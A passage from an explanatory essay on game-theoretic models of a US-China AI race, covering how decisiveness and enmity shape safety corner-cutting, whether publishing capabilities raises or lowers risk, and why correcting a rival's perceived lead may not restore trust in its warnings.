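- Each unit of safety takes one unit off the state's performance.
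- The better performer is more likely to win, but not certain to.
- Only the winner uses the technology, and its level of safety is the chance that it avoids a disaster.
- Winning is worth 1 point, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 minus enmity.

How much a better performance helps depends on what the researchers call decisiveness, or *m*. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

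**1 / (1 + e^(−m·d))**

With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% when it is 20. In a decisive race, a state can therefore greatly improve its odds of winning by cutting safety slightly.

One study compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. States that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger and making capabilities public reduces risk. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the second effect can be stronger. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public switched from reducing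 risk to increasing it when decisiveness reached about 6.

In a third version, neither state knows even its own capability. This is never more dangerous than the version in which each state knows only its own capability. States that can't tell whether they are strong or weak don't know whether cutting corners would help them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the missile gap and the space race. They suggest that credible Soviet figures might have prevented the rapid American missile build-up that followed Moscow's boasts. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration in a close race, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, and they concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

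The model also assumes that public information is true and that both states believe it. Neither state boasts, bluffs or issues warnings, and both know from the start that a disaster is possible. The model can therefore suggest what may happen once a state believes its rival, but it can't predict whether the state will do so.

The effect of openness about AI capabilities depends largely on whether recursive self-improvement makes small leads grow. If it does, the race is probably decisive, and news that the United States and China are close could lead both to neglect safety. An American demonstration meant to frighten Beijing might then speed up China's programme. If small leads don't grow, openness is more likely to help.

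### Why correcting a mistaken lead may not restore trust

A state may distrust a rival's warning because it has a false belief about who is ahead. Correcting that belief may not make the warning more believable, because the correction can make the rival seem less competent without removing doubts about its motives.

In the earlier example, a warning that the leader gave up nothing to issue raised a listener's belief from 20% to 30%. If the listener then learns that this rival is actually behind and judges correctly only two times in three, and nothing else changes, the same warning raises belief only to 24%. To take the warning as seriously as before, the listener would have to raise its estimate of the rival's sincerity from 50% to 89%. The listener might raise that estimate somewhat, because the rival has no lead to protect, but a rival that is behind has its own reason to want others to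 slow down.

Correcting an overestimate of a rival's lead can also damage the rival's reputation for honesty. The satellite photographs that disproved the missile gap also showed that Khrushchev had been bluffing, so Americans had reason to trust Soviet statements less even as their fear of Soviet missiles became less justified.

Correcting a listener's overestimate of a rival's lead works only if the listener believes the correction. Americans who overestimate China can download many of its best models and test them. Chinese officials who overestimate the United States can't test a model that OpenAI or Anthropic hasn't released, and an American assurance that the lead is small would be another claim from an interested party.

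Some grievances don't depend on the exact size of the lead, so correcting the estimate wouldn't remove them either. Chinese commentators who resent American chip controls would still resent them if the lead turned out to be three months instead of seven.
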